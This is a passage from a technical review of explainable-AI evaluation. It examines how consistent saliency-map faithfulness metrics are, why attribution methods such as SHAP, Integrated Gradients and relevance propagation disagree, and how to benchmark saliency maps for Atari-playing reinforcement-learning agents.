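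Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. First, edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of even colour, and setting those areas to the mean removes little information. Second, SHAP and gradient times input produce negative scores, so the least-relevant-first order starts with pixels that supposedly count against the predicted class. Hiding those pixels should raise the classifier's confidence, but it was already above 99% on 59% of the images, so it could barely rise. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or less, both methods beat a random order. The softmax probability of an agent's chosen action has the same upper limit, but a q-value does not.

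The reversal is related to the conflict between deletion and insertion. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that hiding the least relevant pixels first, until none are left, produces the same images in reverse order as inserting the most relevant pixels first. Tomsett and colleagues stopped after hiding about 10% of the pixels, so they tested only the last part of the insertion curve, where most of the image is visible.

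They also checked whether different metrics agree. For each saliency method, they computed the Spearman correlation between its scores under two metrics across all the images. The correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.77. The Pearson metric correlated with the most-relevant-first AOPC at 0.00 to 0.34. Even two versions of the same AOPC with different replacements correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.

A third test measures whether the scores of different saliency methods rise and fall together across images. The average correlation was between 0.13 and 0.67, depending on the metric. This test is of little use for an agent's raw q-values, because some frames have higher q-values than others. If method A scores 10, 20 and 50 on three frames and method B scores 11, 19 and 51, the correlation is very high for that reason alone, even though the better method changes from frame to frame.

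Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one task, and they conclude only that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. They advise users to repeat the tests on their own network and data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) goes further, citing them for the claim that the method one metric ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another. Tomsett and colleagues did find such a reversal, but one experiment with four methods cannot show how often it happens.

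### Other networks and data sets

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, computed alpha for 12 saliency methods and eight metrics on five image collections, using 100 to 200 images from each. On photographs of cars, alpha was 0.61 for average drop, which multiplies the image by the saliency map and measures how much confidence the classifier loses. Alpha was 0.07 for a version that uses the reversed map.

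They then retrained the network in several ways to see whether alpha would change. In one version, they added partly hidden images to the training data and used a loss function that discourages overconfidence. On the cars, alpha for the reversed-map metric rose from 0.07 to 0.36, but alpha for average drop fell from 0.61 to 0.50. Across all metrics and collections, alpha rose by about 0.07 on average. Alpha therefore depends on the network, the data and the methods in the comparison, as well as on the metric.

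Retraining is an awkward remedy for explaining an existing agent, because it produces a different one. It can also lower performance. The version with the largest average gain in alpha, 0.08, reduced accuracy on bird photographs from 76.6% to 70.0%.

Gomez and Mouchère also estimated how many images a benchmark needs to keep the same winner with 95% probability. Comparing four backpropagation methods required 26% of the images on average, while comparing a mixed group of Score-CAM, RISE and SmoothGrad required 81%. They assumed each method's observed share of first places was its true share, so the estimate can show that a smaller benchmark would probably pick the same winner as the full one, but not that this winner is correct.

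Gevaert and colleagues extended the comparison to 14 methods and eight image data sets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. They concluded that the metrics seem to measure different things and that results on one data set do not necessarily carry over to another. If results don't carry over between collections of photographs, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to Atari screens.

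### When metrics disagree with each other

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, tested eight saliency methods on ImageNet photographs. Changing the settings of a metric made fairly little difference: the correlations between settings were 0.78 to 0.95 for insertion and 0.87 to 0.97 for deletion. But insertion and deletion conflicted, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.72. (The paper calls agreement between settings "internal consistency", a term that Tomsett and colleagues use for agreement between metrics.)

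These negative correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each one comes from a single method's scores across many images. When the classifier is sure about an image, its output stays high for much of both curves, which is good for the insertion score and bad for the deletion score, and when it is unsure, its output is low throughout and the effects are reversed. The two metrics would then conflict even for random maps. Testing whether they rank the methods differently requires comparing their rankings within each image.

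In a second, more convincing experiment in the same paper, Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which normally consist of scattered dots. Insertion scores improved considerably and deletion scores got slightly worse. Blurring adds no information about the network, so the two metrics must depend partly on how spread out the map is.

Two metrics can disagree even if neither is faulty. In this example, an agent's q-value rises by 10 if both an enemy and a gun are visible, and by 3 if a shield is visible. The table shows the insertion and deletion curves for three orders of importance, with the sum of each curve in brackets.

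| Order | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy, gun, shield | 0, 0, 10, 13 (23) | 13, 3, 3, 0 (19) |
| Enemy, shield, gun | 0, 0, 3, 13 (16) | 13, 3, 0, 0 (16) |
| Shield, enemy, gun | 0, 3, 3, 13 (19) | 13, 10, 0, 0 (23) |

The second order scores best of the three on deletion and worst on insertion because the two metrics correctly measure different things. Once the enemy is hidden, hiding the gun changes nothing, so hiding the shield next gives a better deletion score. Revealing the enemy adds nothing until the gun is also revealed, so showing the two together gives a better insertion score.

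*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes three definitions of faithfulness that can rank the same pair of explanations differently. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls when the features marked as important are removed, and sufficiency measures how much it falls when only those features remain. Infidelity measures how well the importance scores predict changes in the output. Because these metrics measure different properties, one should decide which property matters before averaging several metrics into one ranking.

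Results on other kinds of network are also mixed. *DocXEval* (2026) compared metric rankings on models that read documents. Sensitivity-n checks whether the summed importance of random sets of features matches the change in output when those features are hidden. It had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with several other faithfulness metrics, but Infidelity had no correlation with any of them.

### Maps that ought to lose

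A metric's consistency is easier to interpret when the comparison includes maps that are known to be bad. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) applied 14 metrics to nine saliency methods and three dummy methods. The dummies were a random map, an edge detector and a fixed bright spot in the centre of the image. They tested two networks on 2,000 ImageNet images and a third on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images.

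Six of the 14 metrics measured faithfulness, and none consistently ranked all three dummies poorly. Two deletion metrics, Pixel Flipping and Selectivity, ranked the random map well on the ResNet-50 networks. Monotonicity Arya, which gives a higher score when the network's output rises as features are added, ranked the central spot first on one data set and last on another. No two faithfulness metrics correlated significantly on every network and data set.

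Of the three dummies, the random map is the strongest test. A central spot may mark useful pixels by luck, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and an edge detector may pick out the object's outline. A random map has neither advantage, so a good rank for it is stronger evidence against the metric. For an agent, the equivalent of the central spot is a map that never changes, such as the average of a method's maps over many frames. It could score well in a game where the paddle always stays near the bottom of the screen. If a method can't beat its own average map, the metric gives no evidence that the method explains individual decisions.

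Stassin and colleagues also repeated the faithfulness tests with four replacement values. Of the faithfulness metrics, Selectivity, which hides square patches rather than pixels, ranked the methods most consistently, with correlations above 0.85 between any two replacements. For Pixel Flipping and Monotonicity Arya, some correlations were below 0.2. But Selectivity was also one of the two faithfulness metrics that favoured random maps.

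Fake-CAM shows that a consistent metric can still fail badly. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021), Poppi, Cornia and colleagues deliberately designed it to be useless. It gives every pixel an importance of 1 except the top left one, which gets 0. Multiplying an image by this map leaves it almost unchanged, so the classifier's confidence barely drops. The table shows results for VGG-16, one of their six networks, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Average increase is the share of images on which confidence goes up.

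| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 |

Fake-CAM had by far the best average drop on all six networks. The paper says it also had the best average increase on all six, but the paper's own results show Score-CAM ahead on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. Deletion identified Fake-CAM as a poor method on all six networks, but insertion did not on VGG-16, where Fake-CAM beat Grad-CAM and two other real methods. Nearly all the pixels in Fake-CAM's saliency maps have the same value, so its deletion and insertion scores depend on how the code breaks ties.

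Fake-CAM's average drop is close to zero on almost any image, so this metric would rank it first very consistently. Gomez and Mouchère found an alpha of 0.61 for the same metric. A saliency map for an agent could get a high score in the same way if the metric kept only the marked pixels and checked whether the agent still chose the same action, because a map that marks the whole screen would always pass. Comparing maps that keep the same share of the screen prevents this. It also prevents methods trained on such a metric from improving their scores just by marking more of the screen.

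### From photographs to an agent's frames

Video is closer to game play than single photographs are. In *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) took 16 frames from each clip and ranked five saliency methods once per clip, on two kinds of network. They measured consistency by the average Spearman correlation between the clips' rankings. The deletion metric was much less consistent than insertion, and in one comparison it gave random maps a better average score than Grad-CAM. They attributed this to the effect of the scattered holes that deletion leaves in the frames, and dropped the metric from their evaluation.

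That decision may have been too quick, because a metric can be consistent and still wrong. Average drop, for example, is consistent but wrong about Fake-CAM. The measure that Li and colleagues used also hides some failures, because it weights each clip by the share of methods that beat a random map on it. Suppose a metric gives the same ranking on half the clips and puts every method below random on the other half. The second half gets no weight, so the metric scores a perfect 1. Reporting consistency and the comparison with random maps separately is safer.

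Frames also differ in how much there is to explain. When the choice of action hardly matters, rankings based on the advantage are mostly noise. Suppose a metric ranks the methods identically in 30% of frames and at random in the rest. Two randomly chosen frames both come from the consistent group only 9% of the time, so alpha is about 0.09. To detect such a group, one can sort the frames into bins by the gap between the best and second-best q-values and compute alpha for each bin. The bins should be fixed before anyone sees the scores, because otherwise it is too easy to pick frames that give the desired result.

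The results also apply only to the kinds of frames in the test. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which uses the same rater analogy, argues that a ranking that holds on most test images will very likely hold on new ones. For an agent, this requires the new frames to come from similar play. Frames from an agent that never loses a life don't show how the methods would rank just before a loss.

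### Repeat runs on the same frame

Tomsett and colleagues did not repeat their measurements to see whether the results changed, which is a standard test of reliability. They considered this test irrelevant because their saliency methods and network always gave the same result for the same image. RISE and LIME can give different results for the same image because they hide random parts of it. A metric that replaces pixels with random noise is also random, even if the saliency maps are fixed.

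One can measure this noise by repeating the whole procedure several times, with different random seeds, on each of a few dozen frames and averaging the rank correlation between runs on the same frame. On average, rankings from different frames can't agree more closely than rankings from repeat runs on the same frame, so this figure is a ceiling for alpha. If alpha is 0.25 and repeat runs agree at only 0.3, most of the inconsistency comes from random sampling, and more masks or noise draws may fix it. If repeat runs agree at 0.95, different frames do favour different methods.

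Varying one source of randomness at a time helps identify where the variation in scores comes from. Redrawing the replacement noise for a fixed map shows how much comes from the metric, and recomputing the map with fixed noise shows how much comes from the method. Using the same noise for every method on a given frame also makes their scores easier to compare. For RISE, the error from random masks halves when the number of masks quadruples. Stassin and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image, and Gomez and Mouchère used 8,000.

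Randomness in a saliency method can also distort the parameter-randomization check. Stassin and colleagues found that their random map did well on a version of this check because the map was different every time. Tests of RISE or LIME, which sample randomly, should therefore use the same random seed before and after randomizing the weights, or compare the change in the map with the difference between two runs on the original network.

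### How much 1,000 frames are worth

Successive frames of a game are nearly the same picture, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of separate photographs. The quantity that matters is usually the difference between two methods' scores. Let r be the correlation between that difference on one frame and on the next. If the correlation fades steadily, to r² two frames apart, r³ three frames apart and so on, then for a long run of n frames the variance of the average is about (1 + r)/(1 − r) times as large as for independent frames. The number of independent frames that would give the same precision is therefore

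n(1 − r) / (1 + r)

With a correlation of r = 0.82 between consecutive frames, 1,000 frames provide about as much information as 99 independent ones. Treating them as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 3.2. Scoring only every tenth frame would take a tenth of the computation and still provide as much information as about 76 independent frames, because frames that far apart have a correlation of only about 0.14.

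The formula fails when the correlation doesn't fade as frames get further apart. Suppose there are ten episodes of 100 frames, and any two frames from the same episode have a correlation of 0.2, however far apart they are. This could happen if each episode reaches a different level. With r = 0.2, the formula gives 667 independent frames, but the correct figure is 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 48.

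Resampling whole episodes works without knowing how the correlation between frames fades. Each resample contains as many episodes as the original data, drawn with replacement, and keeps all their frames. The ranking is recomputed on each of several thousand resamples. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each difference between methods, and the share of resamples in which a method comes first shows how secure its lead is. Tomsett and colleagues resampled single images, which is reasonable for separate photographs but would make the intervals far too narrow for consecutive frames.

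The episodes must also differ. Many Atari games are deterministic, so an agent that always plays its best action from the same starting position may repeat the same episode. Random starting positions or occasional random actions prevent this, although they change which states the agent reaches.

Alpha needs a further adjustment because neighbouring frames tend to give similar rankings. With ten equally long episodes, about a tenth of all pairs of frames come from the same episode. If those pairs agree at 0.9 and the rest at 0.1, alpha is about 0.18, nearly twice the agreement between separate episodes. Averaging the rank correlation only over pairs of frames from different episodes avoids this problem. Resampling can draw the same episode twice, so pairs of frames from two copies of an episode must also be excluded, because each frame would agree perfectly with its copy.

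Running more episodes with one agent provides evidence about only that agent. Another agent trained the same way from a different random starting point may use different features, so a claim about agents in general requires several separately trained agents. Resampling the agents first, and then the episodes within each agent, gives a confidence interval. With three agents, there are only ten distinct ways to draw three agents with replacement. This is too few for a useful interval, so it is better to show the ranking for each agent.

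### Stable averages over inconsistent frames

A benchmark compares average scores, which can be stable even when rankings differ from one input to the next. With an alpha of 0.13 and 10,000 independent images, the average ranking would almost certainly be nearly the same on another 10,000 images of the same kind. Tomsett and colleagues conclude from their low alphas that average scores are an unreliable guide to how faithful the methods will be on future images, which is right for any one image but not for the average over many.

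Suppose method A beats method B on 55% of frames. With 1,000 independent frames, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so A's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the 1,000 frames carry only as much information as 99 independent ones, the standard error is 5 points and the lead could easily be due to chance. In either case, B does better on 45% of the frames tested, so knowing that A is better on average is little help to someone who wants to understand one surprising move.

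The table lists the figure that answers each question and what to resample to find its uncertainty.

| Question | Figure to report | What to resample |
|---|---|---|
| Would another run on this frame give the same ranking? | Rank correlation between repeat runs | Random seeds |
| Does the ranking on one frame predict the ranking on another? | Krippendorff's alpha | Whole episodes |
| Which method is better on average for this agent? | Average difference in score | Whole episodes |
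| Which method is better on average for agents trained this way? | Average difference for each agent | Agents, then episodes |
| Would another metric or replacement value give the same average ranking? | Rank correlation between the two average rankings | Whole episodes |

More data can make an average more precise, but researchers can't use it to decide which replacement value or order of removal is right. Tomsett and colleagues used 10,000 images and had very narrow intervals around their averages, yet the top-ranked method still changed when they replaced the pixels with random colours instead of the mean.

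## Measuring how far saliency methods disagree about which features matter

Saliency methods often mark different features on the same screen. Comparing two methods' maps directly measures this disagreement, without scoring either map. Disagreement between metrics is a separate problem, in which the same maps get different rankings.

### Overlap, order and sign

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, gave the problem its name and its first systematic statement. They began by asking 25 data scientists when two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Most pointed to differences in which features came top, in their order, or in their sign. All but one said that the importance scores of different methods are not directly comparable. Krishna and colleagues therefore defined six measures that use only ranks and signs. The simplest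 is feature agreement, the overlap between the top k features of maps A and B:

|topₖ(A) ∩ topₖ(B)| / k

In this example, two maps rank ten features of a Pong screen by the absolute value of their scores. Both put the ball first. Map A puts the agent's paddle second and the opponent's paddle third. Map B swaps the two paddles and gives the opponent's paddle a negative score, while every other score is positive. The other seven features are background patches with scores near zero, and map B ranks them in the reverse of map A's order. The table shows the six measures. The first four use only each map's top three features (k = 3), and the last two use all ten.

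| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that the maps have in common | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that the maps also put in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common that also have the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 0.31 |
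| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that the maps put in the same order | 0.51 |

The maps have the same top three features but correlate weakly overall. The squared differences in rank add up to 114, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 114 / (10 × 99), or 0.31. The two paddles contribute only 2 of the 114, and the background contributes the rest. Two maps can also correlate more strongly without sharing any of their top three features. If they differ only in that one swaps the top three features with the next three, the correlation is 0.67.

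The background has even more influence when the features are pixels, because an 84-by-84 frame has 7,056 of them. If two maps rank the top 100 pixels identically and the rest in random order, their rank correlation is only about 0.04. A low correlation over all pixels may therefore be due only to noise in the empty parts of the screen, so reporting the overlap of the top pixels as well is useful.

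The measures also have different chance levels. For random maps, rank correlation averages 0, pairwise rank agreement averages 0.5, and feature agreement averages k divided by the number of features. In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, so random maps would average a feature agreement of 0.71. Any two such sets share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6.

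### How much the methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They used two tabular data sets, one set of news articles, and one set of photographs.

The seven-feature experiment used a neural network that predicts whether a defendant will get a high risk score for reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative on several defendants. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad throughout, as did gradient times input with Integrated Gradients. But the gradient disagreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, even though both are gradient methods. On the news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

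On the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad hardly agreed at all, with a rank correlation of 0.001. The first pair scored whole regions of each image, taken from hand-made outlines of the objects, and the second pair scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on how finely the image is divided. That is likely, but the two comparisons also used different methods, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the division alone.

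Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In about a third of the answers, people preferred one method because of its theory or publication date, and in another third they chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested a metric such as faithfulness. Choosing by intuition is particularly risky with game-playing agents, because an agent may have learned a strategy that no human player would use.

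### Different methods answer different questions

Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, sort the methods into four groups:

- The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature.
- Gradient times input and relevance propagation estimate each feature's contribution relative to a fixed reference, often zero.
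- Integrated Gradients and the similar method DeepLIFT estimate it relative to a baseline that the user chooses.
- Deep SHAP and related methods estimate it relative to the average prediction, using many baselines.

A simple sum shows how this changes a ranking. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, the first feature averages 0 and the second averages 2. For the input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.2, the methods give these scores:

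| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | 1 | 2.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of the averages | 1 | 0.2 |

All four rows are correct. The second feature contributes more than the first relative to zero, but less relative to its own average. Similarly, in Breakout, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can assign credit to every brick on the screen. If the baseline is the average frame, a brick that is present in nearly every frame gets almost no credit, because its pixels barely differ from the baseline.

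Koenen and Wright tested the methods on artificial data for which they knew each feature's true effect. For each feature, they correlated a method's scores with the true effects across 1,000 inputs. When they centred the data on zero, most methods outside the first group agreed closely with the true effects and with one another. The main exception was a version of relevance propagation that weights positive and negative contributions differently. Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement.

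They also overstate their results by saying that they contradict the disagreement problem. They correlate scores for one feature across many inputs, while Krishna and colleagues compare many features within one input. Adding 2 to a feature's score on every input leaves their correlation unchanged but can move that feature from last place to first within each input, so both findings can be true. The artificial data also had no correlated or interacting features, and the networks were small and fully connected. Features on a game screen interact all the time, so baselines may explain less of the disagreement there.

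The gradient estimated individual effects poorly, but it was among the best methods at distinguishing the ten features that affected the output from ten that did not. A ranking of methods can therefore reverse when the question changes, even if the true answer to each question is known.

### When a disagreement is evidence of error

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* contains the main reply to Krishna and colleagues. It argues that a disagreement is informative about the network only if both methods use the same baseline, the same definition of a missing feature, and the same path or set of perturbations. Otherwise the disagreement reflects those choices. The survey recommends four steps:

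1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, for example pixels or superpixels.
2. Compare their baselines and their definitions of a missing feature.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it with many more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier steps do not explain it.

If one saliency map explains the Q-value and another explains the probability of the chosen action, a difference between them is not evidence that either is wrong.

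But the condition is so strict that few disagreements can meet it. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), Integrated Gradients and SHAP explain the same output with the same baseline, and both treat a missing feature as zero. They differ only because they take different paths from the baseline to the input. Two exact methods that match on every choice, including the path, are usually the same method, so any remaining disagreement comes mostly from sampling error or a mistake in the code. Even knowing why maps differ, someone who has to pick one must still decide which question they want answered.

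### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

There are at least three things to explain about an agent. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) separate behaviour (which action the agent takes), outcomes (the return it then gets, which is its total future reward) and predictions (an estimate of that return). They compute Shapley values, the game-theory scores behind SHAP, for each.

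In their example, a vehicle passes two junctions, each with a sign that gives the direction and distance to its destination. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. The vehicle follows the arrows. Each move costs 1 point and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to an equally short route, but the wrong turn at the second takes the vehicle off the map. The table shows the credit for the direction on the sign, and the distance gets the same credit in every case.

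| What the credit explains | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: the probability of the turn it takes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: the return it gets | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction: the estimate of its return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

To model a missing feature, Beechey and colleagues average over all the states that match the visible features. When the whole sign is hidden, the vehicle could be at either junction, so it turns right with a probability of 0.5. Seeing either feature identifies the first junction and raises this probability to 1, so the two features share a credit of 0.5 for the turn. The return from the first junction is 8 whichever way the vehicle turns, so neither feature gets any credit for the outcome. The estimated return is 8.5 when the sign is hidden and 8 when either feature is visible, so the two share a credit of −0.5 for the estimate.

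So the direction gets positive, zero and negative credit in the same state, and all three scores are right. At the second junction, a random turn would give an average return of 4 instead of 9, so the sign also matters for the outcome.

The scores also depend on how a missing feature is defined. If the vehicle uses only the arrow and picks a random turn whenever the arrow is hidden, the direction gets 0.5 for behaviour and the distance gets 0. Averaging over matching states instead gives the distance half the credit, even if the vehicle never uses it, because the distance also identifies the junction. Similarly, when the opponent's paddle in Pong follows the ball, its position reveals the ball's height, so the paddle can get credit even if the agent looks only at the ball.

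An explanation of an agent's q-values does not always explain its behaviour, though people sometimes treat it as if it did. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes a small grid where the best move is always north. In one state, the vertical coordinate has a Shapley value of −0.5 for the q-value, because it shows that the goal is still far away. Hiding the coordinate would change neither the move nor the return.

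The same distinction applies to saliency maps. The value map of Noise Sensitivity explains a prediction, whereas SARFA is meant to explain behaviour, so SARFA may not highlight a displayed score that the value map does. Neither method explains outcomes, because neither involves running the agent onward after hiding a feature. Beechey and colleagues do calculate outcomes, but only for small problems. They describe Minesweeper on a 4-by-4 board, with about 175,000 states, as near the practical limit for exact Shapley values, and an Atari screen is far beyond that limit.

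### Saliency summed over objects

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of saliency map on game-playing agents. "Attention" here means the share of saliency that falls on each object, not the attention layers of a transformer. They labelled the pixels of each object, such as the ball, the paddle and the bricks, in 50 inputs where every object was visible and none overlapped. They added up the saliency within each object and averaged it over the inputs. They repeated this throughout training to track how each object's share changed.

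Their main method was relevance propagation, in two stages. The first stage finds the relevance Rₖ of each neuron k in the last hidden layer to the network's output, and keeps the neurons that account for 90% of the total. The second stage traces each of those neurons back to the pixels. The score of an object o is

h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) × Σₚ Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

where x runs over the N inputs and p runs over the pixels of the object.

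Beylier and colleagues applied the other three methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad and the blur-based method of Greydanus and colleagues) directly to the last hidden layer, without weighting its neurons by their relevance to the output. By the standard of *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, these methods therefore explain a different quantity from relevance propagation, so some disagreement is to be expected. In the actor-critic agents, that layer feeds both the choice of action and the value estimate, so the three methods' maps mix features that affect the action with features that affect the value estimate.

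The comparison covered Breakout and Space Invaders, with five agents for each of four training algorithms, and three variants of a custom Pong, with 50 agents each. One variant had a single ball, one had a second ball that earned the agent no reward, and one had a second ball that the agent was rewarded for hitting.

| Game | What the four methods agreed on | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | How shares changed during training; DQN and its variant QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks | SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight in the actor-critic agents A2C and PPO |
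| Space Invaders | How shares changed during training | The size of each object's share |
| Custom Pong | Which ball got more saliency in each two-ball variant | All but relevance propagation gave more weight to the agent's displayed score, and over 60% of saliency to the background |

The agreement in the first two rows is based on comparing plotted curves, not on a measure such as rank correlation. It is still useful evidence because the same pattern appeared with methods that work quite differently.

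Noise in the maps could explain why the trends agreed but the sizes did not. Suppose an accurate map gives the bricks 60% of the saliency in one agent and 20% in another, and the bricks cover 90% of the labelled pixels. If half the saliency is noise spread evenly over the labelled pixels, the shares become 75% and 55%. The first agent still relies more on the bricks, but the gap has halved and both figures are too high. Beylier and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's noisy maps may similarly spread saliency from the ball and the score display onto the bricks. Comparing the same object across agents is therefore safer than comparing a large object with a small one.

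Beylier and colleagues cite relevance propagation's sharper focus on objects as a reason to choose it. This focus makes the maps easier to read but does not show that they are more faithful, since an agent may actually use the background. Their version of relevance propagation also keeps only positive contributions in most layers. Koenen and Wright found that versions that weight positive and negative contributions unequally recovered true effects poorly, although they tested on much simpler data.

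### What the agents did

Beylier and colleagues also checked some of the patterns by changing the game, partly because Atrey and colleagues had found that researchers seldom test their interpretations of saliency maps. In Breakout, relevance propagation put about 60% of the saliency on the bricks for DQN and QR-DQN agents, and about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. Recolouring the bricks cut the DQN and QR-DQN agents' scores almost to zero at times during training, but barely affected the A2C and PPO agents' scores. Recolouring the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the four agents.

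This supports the finding that DQN and QR-DQN depend more on how the bricks look, but it doesn't show that 60% is the right figure. It is also weak evidence against the extra weight SmoothGrad gives to the bricks in A2C and PPO, because those agents might use the bricks' positions but not their colour.

In the custom Pong, Beylier and colleagues gave 20 agents from each variant 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents most often went for the ball with more saliency. Those trained with an unrewarded second ball still went for it some of the time, and it still had some saliency. These trials are good evidence of which ball mattered more to the agents, and all four methods ranked the two balls correctly.

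A third test used a simulated arm that had to press coloured buttons. The buttons received more saliency in agents trained with moving buttons than in agents trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009, ten agents per group). The gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The agents trained with moving buttons also performed far worse, with an average score of −4.5 against 76.4, so the groups differed in performance as well as in how much they needed to see the buttons. This makes the test harder to interpret than the recolouring test, which changed the game for agents that were already trained.

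### Whether agreement is evidence of faithfulness

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence that they are right when their errors are more independent. Suppose each method identifies the most important of four objects on 60% of frames. If they err independently and their wrong picks are spread evenly over the other three objects, they are right on 87% of the frames where they agree. If they still err on independent frames but always pick the same wrong object, perhaps because it is the largest, that figure falls to 69%. If one method is a copy of the other, the figure is only 60%, because the second map adds no information.

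Some methods agree because their calculations are the same or closely related. Koenen and Wright note that the basic form of relevance propagation gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input in networks that use only ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero. SmoothGrad averages gradients, so its strong agreement with the gradient in the study by Krishna and colleagues is weak evidence for either method. Methods can also agree because they respond to the image instead of the network. Two methods that act like edge detectors, as Guided Backpropagation did in the parameter-randomization check, would agree on almost any screen.

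Training can also create agreement between methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something to control when training the network. That may be convenient for users, but high agreement on such a network partly reflects the training target, so it is weaker evidence that the maps are faithful.

Agreement between unrelated methods is stronger evidence, particularly when they agree on a comparison that a shared error would not produce. All four methods in the study by Beylier and colleagues might overrate large objects, but that alone would not make the bricks appear to matter more to DQN than to A2C on the same 50 inputs. The recolouring test, which did not use saliency maps, also supported the difference.

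A count of how many methods mark a feature should therefore treat related methods as one. If the gradient, SmoothGrad and gradient times input all mark the bricks and a perturbation method marks the ball, the split is closer to one against one than to three against one. Similarly, three closely related methods may take the top three places in a ranking because of a single shared property, such as how widely they spread saliency over the screen.

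## What the Atari benchmark of perturbation methods supports

Huber and colleagues posted their benchmark in 2021 and revised it in 2022. They describe it as the first to compute and compare the faithfulness of different saliency methods on deep reinforcement-learning agents. Most of its rankings change a great deal, and several nearly reverse, when the hidden pixels are replaced with noise instead of black. The contrast between Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA holds in all four games as long as the replacement is black.

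### Four agents and sixteen rankings

The benchmark uses one DQN agent for each of four games: Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. DQN plays Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two badly, so the test covers both strong and weak play. Each agent's input is the last four frames, in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels. Huber and colleagues took a stream of 1,000 states from each game and used the insertion metric to score a saliency map of each state.

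The benchmark covers five methods: Occlusion Sensitivity, Noise Sensitivity, SARFA, RISE and LIME. LIME appears in three versions, named after the algorithms that divide the screen into superpixels (Felzenszwalb, Quickshift and SLIC), so each ranking has seven entries plus a random-map control. The insertion metric has four versions, because it tracks either the q-value or the advantage of the chosen action, and the hidden pixels are either black or uniform random noise. Applying these four versions to four games gives 16 rankings.

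The q-value scores need careful interpretation. Huber and colleagues divided each q-value by the one for the full screen, so every curve ends at 1. With black replacement, random maps score between 0.51 and 0.56 in three of the games, which suggests that a score is the average height of the curve. Occlusion Sensitivity's 3.08 in Pac-Man would then mean that the partly covered screens had, on average, three times the q-value of the full screen. This can happen if the features that raise the q-value are revealed first and those that lower it are revealed last. Unfamiliar frames or division by a q-value close to zero could have the same effect. Noise Sensitivity is at a disadvantage here because it discards the sign of each change, and it ranks last or second to last in all four games on this version of the metric.

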